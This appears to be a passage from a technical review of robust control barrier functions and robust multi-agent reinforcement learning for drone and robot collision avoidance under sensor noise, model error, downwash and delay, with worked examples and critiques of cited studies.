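Dean and colleagues' filter evaluates the barrier condition only at the estimated state and adds a margin. Other filters search for a single command that is safe in every state the robot might be in. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) shows that these set-based filters can leave a robot unable to choose which way to go around an obstacle. If the obstacle is almost straight ahead, the position estimate may be too uncertain to tell whether the robot is slightly to the left or right of the obstacle's centre. The robot should steer left in one case and right in the other, and no steering command suits both, so it slows down or stops.

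Their drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF) combines the two approaches:

min over possible states s of [A(s) + α(h(s))] + B(x̂)·u ≥ 0.

It assumes the worst case for the part that doesn't depend on the command, but steers according to the estimate. This avoids the indecision, but B may be wrong. After computing a command, the robot can check whether the left-hand side is large enough to cover the worst possible error in B. If so, the command is safe at the true state. Otherwise, safety isn't guaranteed for that step.

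A second version, the neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF), replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. The network first learns to reproduce the margin of the DMR-CBF. It then trains in simulation, with penalties for safety violations and unnecessary corrections, which makes it less cautious. This version has no formal guarantee.

Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. Each run had a constant random error, and there were 1,000 runs per setting. These are the results for a noise level of 0.3, which in the study's simpler two-dimensional model meant position errors of up to 0.3 m in each direction:

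| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Adaptive filter with a margin at the estimate | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based filter | 0% | 2% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The comparison omits Dean and colleagues' original filter, which Rober and colleagues consider difficult or impossible to construct for large errors.

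Rober and colleagues also tested the NMR-CBF on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They made the task harder by adding an artificial sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the NMR-CBF and in seven of ten with an ordinary CBF. If the two filters were equally safe, chance would put all three collisions in the ordinary CBF's trials about one time in ten, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The researchers had also set the NMR-CBF's error bound to cover both known errors. All their tests used one robot and stationary obstacles.

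### Limiting the probability of a violation

When an error has no firm upper bound, a designer may prefer to limit the probability of a violation. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) does this for teams of robots. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, do it for a single robot among an unknown number of moving objects.

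The robot represents what it knows as a cloud of weighted particles, each of which is a possible position and velocity of an object. The total weight in any region is the expected number of objects there. Let Λ be the total weight in the region where an object would be too close. If the objects are independent and their number follows a Poisson distribution, this region is empty with a probability of e^(−Λ). To keep the risk of a violation at or below τ, the robot therefore needs

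Λ ≤ ln(1 / (1 − τ)).

For a risk of 5%, the expected number of objects in the danger zone can be at most 0.051. If 3,000 particles represent four objects, at most 38 particles may lie in the zone, and the barrier function keeps the others out.

Han, Chen and colleagues prove that the robot keeps to this limit between measurements. A new measurement can change the cloud suddenly, especially if an object comes into view close to the robot. The robot can leave room for such jumps by using a stricter limit, such as 1% instead of 5%. But this covers an increase of only 0.04 expected objects, far less than the one object that may have appeared. The risk limit also applies to each moment separately, so the risk over a whole journey can be much higher.

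Han, Chen and colleagues ran each method 100 times in a simulation where a robot had to keep four moving objects within its field of view. With their method, the robot never lost sight of an object at a risk level of 1%, and did so in five runs at 20%. With barrier functions that reduced the cloud to a single best estimate per object, it lost sight of one in 31 or 49 runs, depending on the choice of estimate. Their method also reduced collisions in other tests, but the method used for comparison ignored the obstacles' velocities, so those tests are weaker evidence about noise. All the tests assumed that the robot knew its own position exactly.

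### Should a filter correct the action or the observation?

The filters described so far change the action. With a learned policy, a filter can instead change the observation to show the worst case and let the policy decide how to react. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches for small unmanned aircraft that rely on satellite positioning.

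In the simulation, about 65 aircraft per run fly along fixed routes that cross and merge. They cruise at 20 m/s, and once per second each aircraft can keep its speed or raise or lower it by 2.57 m/s. Two aircraft coming within 100 m of each other counts as a near mid-air collision. The policy was trained with accurate positions and rarely caused near mid-air collisions under those conditions.

Zongo and Wei model poor satellite reception as

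o = (1 − R)s + Rξ

where s is the true state, o is what the aircraft observes, and R is the severity, from 0 to 1. An adversary chooses the false state ξ so that it hides danger. It can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 m and each speed by up to 2 m/s, but headings stay correct. At R = 0.5, the errors can therefore reach 30 m and 1 m/s.

Both filters first assume a severity R_max and compute the most dangerous state consistent with the observation. In that state, each pair of aircraft is closer together and closing faster than observed. At R_max = 0.7, the gap is up to 84 m smaller along each coordinate.

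The action filter then applies the barrier function

h = ‖r‖² − 100² + α·(r·v)

to this worst case, where r is the relative position in metres, v is the relative velocity, and α is now a constant in seconds that determines how strongly the closing speed counts. After the next step, h must be at least 80% of its current value. If the policy's action fails this test, the filter chooses the nearest one that passes. The observation filter has no such test. It gives the worst-case state to the policy and carries out whatever action the policy chooses.

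The action filter made no measurable difference in the main comparison. The observation filter prevented most near-collisions, as these averages over 100 runs with R_max = 0.7 show:

| Severity R | Near-collisions per run, no filter | Near-collisions per run, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
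| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei report an average reduction of 90%. The average minimum separation rose from 250 m to 375 m. The filter still worked at R = 1, where the true errors were larger than it assumed.

With accurate positions, however, the observation filter increased near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. This is only two events against eight, which could be chance, but near-collisions with accurate positions also increased at R_max = 1, so the effect is probably real. Zongo and Wei attribute the increase to false alarms. With R_max = 0.1, the filter corrected too little and lost most of its benefit once R reached 0.25.

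#### Why the action filter didn't help

Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, but the barrier condition covers only the next step. When the filter replaces an action, it interrupts a sequence that might have worked. Some of their results support this. At R_max = 1 and low severity, the filter replaced nearly every action without making the aircraft safer. A permitted action almost always existed, so a lack of options wasn't the cause. Raising α makes the filter intervene earlier, and near-collisions rose from a moderate level at α = 1 s to nearly the unfiltered level at 10 s. The observation filter worked about equally well for all values of α from 1 to 20 s.

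This result may not apply to all action filters, because Zongo and Wei added a handwritten barrier function to an already trained policy with only three actions. They suggest that training a policy and a barrier function together could work better. They also point out that an action filter, unlike an observation filter, can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy.

In this case, though, the guarantee would be limited. The filter predicts the next step as if the neighbour kept its speed, although the neighbour can change its speed too. The barrier function also counts two aircraft less than 100 m apart as safe if they are moving apart fast enough.

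The observation filter depends on the policy reacting sensibly to the worst-case state. It could also fail if an adversary falsified headings, for example by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. Zongo and Wei didn't measure how much the extra caution delays traffic.

### When no policy is best in every state

A designer could also train the agents against the worst possible observations from the start. Han, Su and colleagues model this as a state-adversarial Markov game. Each agent has its own adversary, which has access to the true state and gives the agent a false one from a permitted set around the true state. The adversaries try to minimise the total reward that the agents are trying to maximise.

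When an adversary chooses the measurement noise, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Suppose a drone meets a neighbour slightly to its left or slightly to its right, and the adversary can make either case look like the other. The drone has no time to stop and can only swerve. Always swerving right avoids every neighbour on the left but hits every neighbour on the right, and always swerving left does the opposite, so no policy is best in both states.

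The same conflict affects Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. A combination can be an equilibrium in one state but not in another that looks the same to the agents. Han, Su and colleagues prove that there isn't always an equilibrium that holds in every state.

He, Han and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* that an equilibrium exists under a certain condition. According to *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023), the proof converts the game into one between two opponents with finitely many strategies and perfect memory. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* describes the condition as a one-to-one mapping between true states and the false ones agents observe. If this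 mapping is also fixed, agents could learn to decode their observations, because no two states look the same. Real sensor noise, however, usually makes different states look the same.

Han, Su and colleagues therefore propose a different goal, the robust agent policy. It maximises

E over starting states s₀ of [min over χ of V(s₀)]

where χ is the adversaries' policy and V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. They prove that such a policy always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite.

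This goal doesn't ensure safety, because it averages over starting states. In the example, suppose the neighbour is on the left 70% of the time and the reward counts only avoided collisions. The robust agent policy is then to always swerve right, which causes a collision in the other 30% of cases. Training can't solve this. The drone needs a better sensor, or it has to slow down early enough to stop.

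To train robust policies, Han, Su and colleagues gave every agent a neural network as its adversary and trained the two against each other. They tested these policies in a task where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. Three standard algorithms earned average rewards of −382 to −391 without noise and −479 to −524 under random noise, while the adversarially trained policies earned −390 under random noise. Against trained adversaries, the adversarially trained policies earned −401 and the standard algorithms earned −516 to −572. These rewards don't show how many collisions occurred.

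Win rates in StarCraft don't measure safety either. Under the strongest noise, teams trained with Li's method won 66% of battles on one map, compared with 12% for a standard algorithm. But a team can win after losing most of its soldiers, and the win rate doesn't show how close the soldiers came to one another.

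## What happens when agents do not move as their model says?

A drone that has its neighbours' exact positions can still hit one of them if its motors or the air around it don't behave as its controller's model predicts. The dynamics disturbance w covers every such difference between the model and the real motion. How well a designer can allow for it depends on its source.

Wind does not depend on what the drones do, so a designer can measure how strong it gets and use that as a bound on the disturbance.

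Model error depends on what the drone does. If a motor delivers 10% less thrust than the model predicts, a drone that should brake at 2 m/s² loses 0.2 m/s², but one that should brake at 0.5 m/s² loses only 0.05 m/s². Engineers sometimes accept such errors on purpose, as when GCBF+ was trained on a simplified drone model. They can also measure some errors in advance. In *Neural-Swarm*, Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) found that existing motor-thrust models were inaccurate because they ignored the battery's charge, so the team mounted its small quadrotors on a scale and measured the thrust at different voltages.

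Agents can also push one another. A drone flying above another blows air down onto it, an effect called downwash. This force is much harder to bound than wind because the team's own movements cause it.

### Correcting the barrier condition

Suppose the state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + w, with ‖w‖ ≤ w̄

where f describes the motion without a command, g describes the effect of the command u, and w̄ is the largest possible disturbance. The barrier function h then changes at the rate

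dh/dt = ∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) + ∇h·w

where ∇h is the gradient, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest and whose length says how fast. The controller can calculate the first term but not the second. In the worst case, w points directly against the gradient, and the second term is −‖∇h‖w̄. The original condition, dh/dt ≥ −α(h), therefore holds for every permitted disturbance if

∇h·(f(x) + g(x)u) − ‖∇h‖w̄ ≥ −α(h).

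This is the robust CBF condition. The correction doesn't depend on the command u, so a filter can find the nearest safe command as quickly as before. If the error is in g, as with a weak motor, the correction must also grow with the size of the command, like the margin in Dean and colleagues' filter for measurement errors.

For example, suppose a drone that sets its own velocity must stay at least 0.3 m from a post, and the wind can push it at up to 0.1 m/s. The barrier function h is the distance to the post minus 0.3 m. Its gradient has length 1, so the correction is 0.1 m/s. With α(h) equal to h per second, the drone may approach at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s when h is 0.5 m. When h is 0.1 m, it may not approach at all. When h is 0, it must try to fly away at 0.1 m/s, which just holds its position against the strongest wind. In calm air, the drone stops 10 cm further from the post than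 it needs to.

The correction for two drones is 0.2 m/s, because the wind might push each towards the other. A uniform wind moves both drones the same way, so the gap between them doesn't change. The worst case for two independent disturbances is therefore too pessimistic for a uniform wind, but not for gusts that hit only one drone.

Training can build in a similar correction. Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF with a loss function that applies a penalty unless the barrier condition holds with a small margin. Where training has achieved this margin, the condition still holds under any disturbance for which ‖∇h‖w̄ is no larger than the margin. The theorem about GCBF does not use the margin.

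### What a filter without the correction still promises

If the filter ignores the wind, the barrier condition can fail by up to ‖∇h‖w̄. Gadipudi and colleagues' bound for imperfect policies then applies here too. With α(h) = γh and a gradient no longer than G,

h ≥ −G·w̄/γ

for a system that starts in the safe set. In the example with the post, the wind can push the drone at most 10 cm past the limit if γ is 1 per second, and at most 2 cm if γ is 5 per second.

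*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* proves more generally that, if the disturbance is small enough, the system stays inside an enlarged version of the safe set and returns to it if pushed slightly outside. The enlarged set grows with the bound on the disturbance. Kolathaya and Ames developed this idea for barrier functions under the name input-to-state safety. The general theorem shows that a small enough bound exists but doesn't give its value, so a designer still has to work it out for a particular robot.

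An enlarged set is harmless if the designer has added a large enough safety margin. In the example, requiring a distance of 0.4 m instead of 0.3 m permits exactly the same speeds as the corrected condition. The margin and the corrected condition differ when the gradient or the wind varies from place to place, because a fixed margin must then be large enough for the worst place and is applied everywhere.

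Raising γ also reduces the intrusion, but it makes old data more dangerous, so a gain chosen only for wind can cause a collision when messages are late.

The bound w̄ usually comes from measurements, which rarely include the worst case. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 errors and uses the largest as the bound. If the errors are independent and conditions don't change, each new error has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. With control steps of 0.03 s, that happens about every 30 seconds. Input-to-state safety makes this less alarming, because the intrusion depends only on the excess. If the wind in the example pushes at 0.15 m/s when the correction allows for 0.1 m/s, the drone comes at most 5 cm too close with γ = 1, however long the wind lasts.

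### When the drones can't brake hard enough

The corrected condition is useful only if some available command satisfies it. Such a command exists in every state when commands are unlimited and always affect h. Real motors have limits, so a function that is a valid barrier function for the ideal model may not be valid under the corrected condition.

For the two head-on drones, the original barrier condition already requires their full braking of 2 m/s² at a gap of 0.80 m. If a disturbance can reduce each drone's braking by 0.5 m/s², the corrected condition requires 2.5 m/s² from each, which neither can deliver. If they start braking at 0.80 m and both lose the 0.5 m/s², they stop 0.13 m apart instead of 0.30 m. The enlarged set does not help either, because the square root in this barrier function has no real value at gaps below 0.3 m.

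The designer has to build the barrier function on the braking that the drones can rely on, which is 1.5 m/s². Each drone then needs

1² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.33 m

to stop, and both must start braking at a gap of

0.3 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.97 m.

At this gap, the corrected condition requires exactly 2 m/s² from each drone, of which 1.5 m/s² slows it down and 0.5 m/s² cancels the disturbance.

| Braking that each drone may lose | Gap at which braking must start |
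|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.80 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.97 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 2.30 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | No gap is enough |

Losing the first 0.5 m/s² of braking adds 17 cm to the gap at which the drones must start to brake, and losing the third 0.5 m/s² adds a metre. Slowing down helps more than keeping further apart, because at 0.5 m/s each, drones that may lose 1.5 m/s² can again wait until the gap is 0.80 m before braking.

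Here too, the gap the drones need depends on the source of the disturbance. Two weak batteries can reduce both drones' braking by 0.5 m/s² at once. But a steady wind along their line of flight makes one drone brake at 1.5 m/s² and the other at 2.5 m/s², so a gap of 0.83 m is enough.

### Downwash between drones

When one of Shi and colleagues' small quadrotors hovers 30 cm above another, its downwash pushes the lower one down with a force equal to the weight of 9 g. The lower drone weighs 34 g, so if it doesn't react, it accelerates downwards at about 2.6 m/s², which is more than the maximum braking deceleration of the drones in the example.

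The corrected barrier condition needs a single bound, w̄, that holds whatever the agents do, and downwash has no useful bound of this kind. The force depends on where the neighbours are and how fast they move past. It is strong when drones are close together, which is when they have the least room for error. A drone can also fly into downwash when it avoids one neighbour by passing underneath another. The forces from several neighbours don't simply add up, so measurements on pairs don't give the bound for a group.

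The equations behind most learned barrier functions do not include such a force. In GCBF, for example, an agent's motion depends only on its own state and command. Designers have usually dealt with downwash by keeping drones well apart. For this type of drone, which measures 9 cm from rotor to rotor, the safety distance is 60 cm.

#### Predicting the force

Shi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the downwash instead. One network processes each neighbour's relative position and velocity in turn, and a second network turns the sum of the first network's outputs into a vertical force. The method can therefore handle any number of neighbours, and the second network can learn how their effects combine. The drone's controller adds enough thrust to cancel the predicted force.

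Downwash pushed the drones apart before they could record much data on it, so Shi and colleagues collected the training data in rounds. They trained a first model on two drones, used it to fly the pair closer together, and then added more drones.

In the tests, each drone flew at its own height, 20 to 25 cm from the next, and all of them swapped sides so that at one moment they were directly above one another. The table shows the largest height error of any drone in six repeats:

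| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 9.4 cm | 13.9 cm | 20.9 cm | 31.4 cm |
| Trained on up to 2 drones | 2.7 cm | 15.0 cm | 29.4 cm | Not reported |
| Trained on up to 3 drones | 2.6 cm | 8.2 cm | 14.0 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Trained on up to 4 drones | 2.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.2 cm | 15.0 cm |

Without downwash prediction, the error with five drones was larger than the vertical distance between them. With three or four drones, the model trained only on pairs did worse than no model, because its training data had no examples of several downwashes combining. Networks trained on three drones roughly halved the error with five, so they did generalize to larger groups.

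Even a drone that predicts downwash perfectly will lose height if its motors are too weak to offset it. The standard motors could lift only about 1.4 times the drone's weight, so Shi and colleagues had fitted stronger ones that could lift up to 2.6 times its weight. In a four-drone test, the downwash on two of the drones was still too strong for their motors. The head-on pair with too little braking power was limited in the same way.

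Shi and colleagues also prove that each drone's distance from its planned path shrinks to a limit. The limit is proportional to how fast the prediction error can change, because the controller corrects a constant error by itself. In principle, a designer could add this distance limit to every drone's safety margin. But the proof assumes that the rate of change has a known bound, and it leaves out the thrust limits that the drones reached in the tests.

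#### Planning around the force

A follow-up, *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020), accounts for thrust limits during planning. The planner predicts the force on every drone along its path and discards paths on which any force becomes too large, including the force a drone would exert on its neighbours. The small drone in this version weighs 34 g and its motors can lift 65 g, which leaves 31 g for downwash and manoeuvres. The designer can raise the force limit to get denser formations or lower it to get more cautious flights.

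A team of 16 drones of two sizes flew as little as 24 cm apart vertically using this planner and a controller that compensates for the predicted forces. The method reduced the worst deviation from the planned paths by up to a factor of three. But the planner runs before the flight, so it doesn't check sudden evasive manoeuvres.

Once a model predicts the downwash, only the prediction error has to be bounded as a disturbance, and it is much smaller than the downwash itself. But the drone then needs its neighbours' positions and speeds to predict its own motion, so a late message or a noisy sensor can make it apply the wrong thrust as well as miscalculate the gap. The tests largely avoided this problem because a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions 100 times per second.

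### Training against the worst of many models

Reinforcement learning can prepare a team for an inaccurate model without predicting the error. In distributionally robust learning, the agents train against a set of transition models, each of which gives the probability of every next state after every joint action. The set surrounds the simulator's model, P₀, and a radius ρ determines its size. One common choice contains every model that follows P₀ with probability 1 − ρ at each step and an arbitrary model with probability ρ. Another, the total variation set, contains every model in which each event's probability is within ρ of its probability under P₀.

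The value of a joint action a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = reward + discount × min over P in the set of E_P[best Q in the next state]

where E_P is the average under model P. The team looks for the action with the best worst-case average.

For the first kind of set, if the worst possible outcome is a failed state with zero value, the minimum is (1 − ρ) times the average under P₀. Training is then the same as ordinary training with a smaller discount factor, such as 0.89 instead of 0.99 for ρ = 0.1. The agents become more robust only in the sense that they give less weight to rewards in the distant future.

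#### Whose worst case?

*Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) gives each agent its own set of models and has it maximise its own worst-case performance. This suits agents with separate interests, but it can mislead a team with a common goal, because the worst case for one agent may not be the worst case for the team.

Suppose two drones deliver parcels, and the wind will come from either the west or the east. Drone 1 can take a direct route, which earns 10 in a west wind and nothing in an east wind, or a sheltered route, which earns 4 in either. Drone 2 has only one route, which earns nothing in a west wind and 20 in an east wind. If drone 1 considers only its own worst case, it takes the sheltered route, and the team earns only 4 in a west wind. With the direct route, the team would earn at least 10 in either wind. Drone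 1 prepared for an east wind, in which the team would have earned 20 even if drone 1 had earned nothing.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, therefore make all agents prepare for the model that is worst for the team. In the example, this is the west wind, in which drone 1 correctly prefers the direct route. Qu and colleagues build this into three existing algorithms, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, which all learn a shared team value through centralised training with distributed execution. VDN adds up the agents' individual values, while the other two combine them in more flexible ways. Qu and colleagues prove that the agents' individual choices still together form the best robust choice for the team. They also prove that the calculated worst-case value doesn't overstate what the team can achieve,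 as long as the real environment lies within the set.

#### Results in buildings and in StarCraft

The main experiments had nothing to do with collisions. The agents controlled the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of simulated buildings. They trained in one environment, and Qu and colleagues then tested them in others. In the hardest test, both the climate and the season differed from training. These are the average scores over five training runs, where higher is better:

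| Algorithm | Standard version | Earlier robust method | Robust, total variation set | Robust, first kind of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.440 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.551 |
| QMIX | 0.478 | 0.383 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.520 | 0.733 | 0.682 |

The total variation set improved on the standard versions by 9% to 43%, and the other set by 4% to 25%. Qu and colleagues summarise the improvement as 10–40%, which fits only the total variation set. For QMIX, the improvement is smaller than the uncertainty of either average. With VDN, the earlier robust method that trains on several environments did equally well. When only the season changed, the total variation set improved scores by 2% to 6%.

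In a second test, teams fought battles in StarCraft while noise distorted the enemy positions they observed, which is measurement noise rather than a dynamics disturbance. A small ρ raised the share of battles won, but a large one made the teams too cautious and lowered it.

Qu and colleagues also report that robust training doesn't necessarily reduce performance in the training environment and sometimes improved it. They suggest that robust training compensates for other weaknesses of teams, such as each agent's limited view. This is plausible for a moderate ρ. However, they chose ρ by testing the agents in two environments that differed from the training one, which an engineer without examples of the real conditions can't do. The finding also doesn't apply to safety margins, because a drone that allows for wind at every moment stays farther from the post even in calm air.

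### Why a good worst-case average doesn't rule out collisions

A robust policy maximises its average score under the worst model in a set, so it can still cause rare collisions. Suppose a direct route earns 10 points, but under the worst model 2% of flights along it end in a collision, which loses 100 points. The route's average score under that model is 8. A detour earns 7 points and never leads to a collision. The robust policy takes the direct route because its worst-case average is higher, even though up to 2% of flights can end in a collision.

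A larger penalty reduces the collision risk the team will accept, but not to zero. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, the team takes the detour in this case, but it would still choose the direct route if the risk were below 0.3%.

The sets are also poorly suited to guaranteeing zero collisions. Both kinds limit how likely an unexpected event is, but not how bad it can be. If nothing else restricts the models, then under one of them the drones can move straight into each other with probability ρ at every step, whatever they do, so no policy is safe against such a set. With ρ = 0.01, that model causes a collision in 72% of 128-step runs. A bound on wind strength, by contrast, allows rare events but excludes impossible ones, which is why the barrier condition can offer a guarantee.

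### Combining robust learning with barrier functions

According to Li, Hu and Wang (2023) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning With Dual Robustness*, safe reinforcement learning usually assumes that nobody interferes with the agent, while robust reinforcement learning usually protects only its performance. They call it an open problem to learn a single policy that is both safe and robust. One reason is that the agent has to learn both which states it can stay safe from despite the worst disturbance and which action is best in those states, and each answer depends on the other. For the head-on drones, a gap of 0.90 m is safe without a disturbance but too small if each drone may lose 0.5 m/s² of braking. A policy that is optimal for the ideal model may therefore steer the drones into states from which they can't recover.

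Some methods learn a description of the disturbance and include it in the barrier function. Xiao and colleagues cite 2020 work by Cheng and colleagues that estimates model uncertainty from data and includes it in robust barrier functions for several agents. They also cite *Safe robust multi-agent reinforcement learning with neural control barrier functions and safety attention mechanism* by Liu, Liu and Yu (2025), which uses an attention mechanism to weight the network's inputs by relevance.

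Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Triggered Safety-Stability Framework for Learning-Based Control of Multiagent System With Uncertain Dynamics*, separate the two tasks instead. During training, the policy learns only to reach its goals, so it can explore freely in the simulator. In operation, a filter corrects its actions with a robust barrier function. The filter also uses a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a robot is from where it should be and must keep falling, apart from a remainder caused by the disturbance. This requirement helps keep the robots moving towards their goals when the filter changes their actions. To save computing time, the filter calculates a correction only when a check of the safety condition shows that one is needed.

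Jia and colleagues tested the method in simulations with several unicycle robots, which can drive and turn but not move sideways. They report that the robots kept strictly to the safety constraints and completed their tasks more efficiently. The policy doesn't have to be robust, so this design avoids the problem that Li and colleagues describe. But it depends on the filter and the policy working well together, which did not happen in Zongo and Wei's simulations with noisy positions.

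## Does protection against one imperfection help against the others?

Real drones face late messages, sensor errors and weak motors at the same time, but engineers often design and test protection against only one of these. Extra distance between drones helps against all three. Training a policy to withstand one of them protects less reliably against the others, and few experiments have tested how much it helps.

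### Thirteen kinds of uncertainty

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared teams trained with three common algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, on 18 simulated tasks: six with drone swarms, six with pairs of robot hands, three with road traffic and three with voltage control in power grids.

Six of their 13 kinds of uncertainty distort what the agents observe. The distortion is random noise, the change that most alters an agent's next action, or the output of an adversary trained to do lasting damage. Each affects either all agents slightly or one agent twice as strongly. Another six replace some of the agents' actions with random ones, the worst ones available at that moment, or those of a trained adversary, again for all agents or for one. The last changes the environment, for example by varying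 the cars' maximum braking between 2 and 3 m/s² in the traffic tasks. For this kind, the researchers drew 50 variations and recorded the worst result.

None of the agent teams encountered these disturbances in training. Li, Mao and colleagues varied one training setting at a time, which gave 34 configurations, and trained each with five random seeds on each of 18 tasks, for a total of 3,060 models (34 × 5 × 18). They evaluated each model in 27 conditions, which gives the 82,620 evaluations that the paper calls "experiments". This calculation doesn't account for the three algorithms, so the true numbers may be higher.

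The 27 conditions are one undisturbed test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience:

robustness = average total reward while the disturbance continues

resilience = average total reward after the disturbance has pushed the team into an unusual state and stopped

Robustness (performing well during a disturbance) and resilience (recovering after it ends) don't always occur together. In one task, two drones with distorted observations got close to their goals but couldn't hold their positions there. Once the distortion stopped, they reached the goals normally, so they were resilient but not robust. In another task, two drones reached their shared goal despite additional, larger obstacles. But when they started from a disturbed state close to the goal, without the extra obstacles, one accelerated too hard and overshot. Li, Mao and colleagues credit this second team with a degree of robustness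 despite its minor collisions, which would count as failures in a safety test.

#### Did robustness carry over?

For every pair of disturbances, Li, Mao and colleagues calculated how strongly the models' scores under one correlated with their scores under the other. The correlations were significantly lower between disturbances of different types (observation, action or environment) than between disturbances of the same type. They also differed significantly depending on whether the disturbances affected one agent or all of them. The researchers conclude that robustness doesn't generalise across types of disturbance, or between disturbances that affect one agent and those that affect all.

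This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A lower correlation doesn't mean there is no correlation. And because no model had trained against any disturbance, the result only shows that models that happen to tolerate one kind don't necessarily tolerate another, not how training against one kind would affect tolerance of the others. For evidence about training, Li, Mao and colleagues cite two earlier methods. EIR-MAPPO made policies robust to wrong actions, but they remained vulnerable to wrong observations. M3DDPG trained agents against small errors across the whole team, but they failed when one agent had a large error.

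The evidence on one agent versus all agents is also weaker than it looks. The reported test used 144 values, but 12 kinds of disturbance form only 66 different pairs, so the test probably counted pairs twice.

A difference between the algorithms suggests that training with one kind of error helps mainly against that kind. MADDPG adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training, and its teams coped best with disturbed actions. Teams trained with MAPPO and HAPPO coped better with distorted observations. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, so the noise may not be the only cause.

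Some improvements helped in general. Teams that did best without disturbances also tended to be the most robust to mild ones, though this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Choosing the best training settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average. One useful change was a higher learning rate for the critic, the network that estimates future reward. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. But the chosen settings also improved the robustness of ERNIE, a separate robust training method, by 66%.

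#### Delay and safety are missing

Li, Mao and colleagues didn't test communication delay, although agents in the traffic tasks exchange messages. They also applied each disturbance separately and set no hard safety constraints. A collision only lowers the reward, and a team can make up for the loss by doing the rest of the task well.

The environment disturbances for drones include obstacle size, the collision penalty and flight length, but not wind, mass or thrust, which matter most for braking. The study therefore can't show whether drones that tolerate noise would also avoid collisions when messages are late or motors are weak.

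### What test suites offer

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a suite of more than 60 tasks in which users can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions and environment, separately or together. Twelve tasks involve several agents, and nine others have safety constraints such as a speed limit, so no task tests whether a team keeps to a safety constraint. In the multi-agent tasks, the agents control different parts of one simulated body, so there are no separate robots that could collide.

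The published multi-agent results cover one of these tasks, in which two agents share control of a running robot. Teams trained with MAPPO and with IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, both did worse when random errors affected their observations, actions or rewards. MAPPO's performance dropped less when the errors affected only some of the agents. The errors were present in both training and testing, and Gu and colleagues didn't test whether teams trained with one kind of error could handle another.

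Gu and colleagues mention time delay as a cause of wrong observations, but their formula calculates the disturbed observation from the current state alone, whereas a delayed observation depends on an earlier state. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a newer library, compares seven such suites and lists only itself and one from 2020 as testing latency. *OmniPiano* (2026) covers robust, safe and multi-agent learning with simulated piano-playing hands. It can combine disturbances to observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction and the hands' starting positions, but it doesn't treat delay as a separate category.

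*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) compares policies for a single drone under wind, model errors, sensor noise and a 60 ms delay, separately and all together. The policies differed most under the delay and under the combination. A policy without a safety certificate was safe in 2% of runs with the delay and in none with the combination. Two policies that used a library of certified controllers were safe in every run of both tests, although their certificate assumes an ideal model without delay. With a delay of 100 ms, no policy stayed safe.

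### Why noise and delay need different protection

Random noise largely cancels out over several readings. If readings are independent, the chance that ten in a row overestimate the gap between two drones is about 1 in 1,000. With delayed data, all ten overestimate it whenever the drones are approaching each other, and the error is largest when they approach quickly. Alves Neto notes that old observations do the most harm in systems that change quickly.

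A policy trained with random noise can learn to treat its readings as right on average. Under delay, the readings are biased, and the bias is largest when a collision is near. Vehicles trained with noise performed badly under delay in the tests described in the next section.

Protection against noise can even make delay worse. Suppose a drone measures its distance to another drone every 0.03 s, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Averaging the last nine readings reduces the standard deviation to 1.7 cm, but those readings are on average 0.12 s old. If the two drones are closing at 2 m/s, this adds an error of 24 cm.

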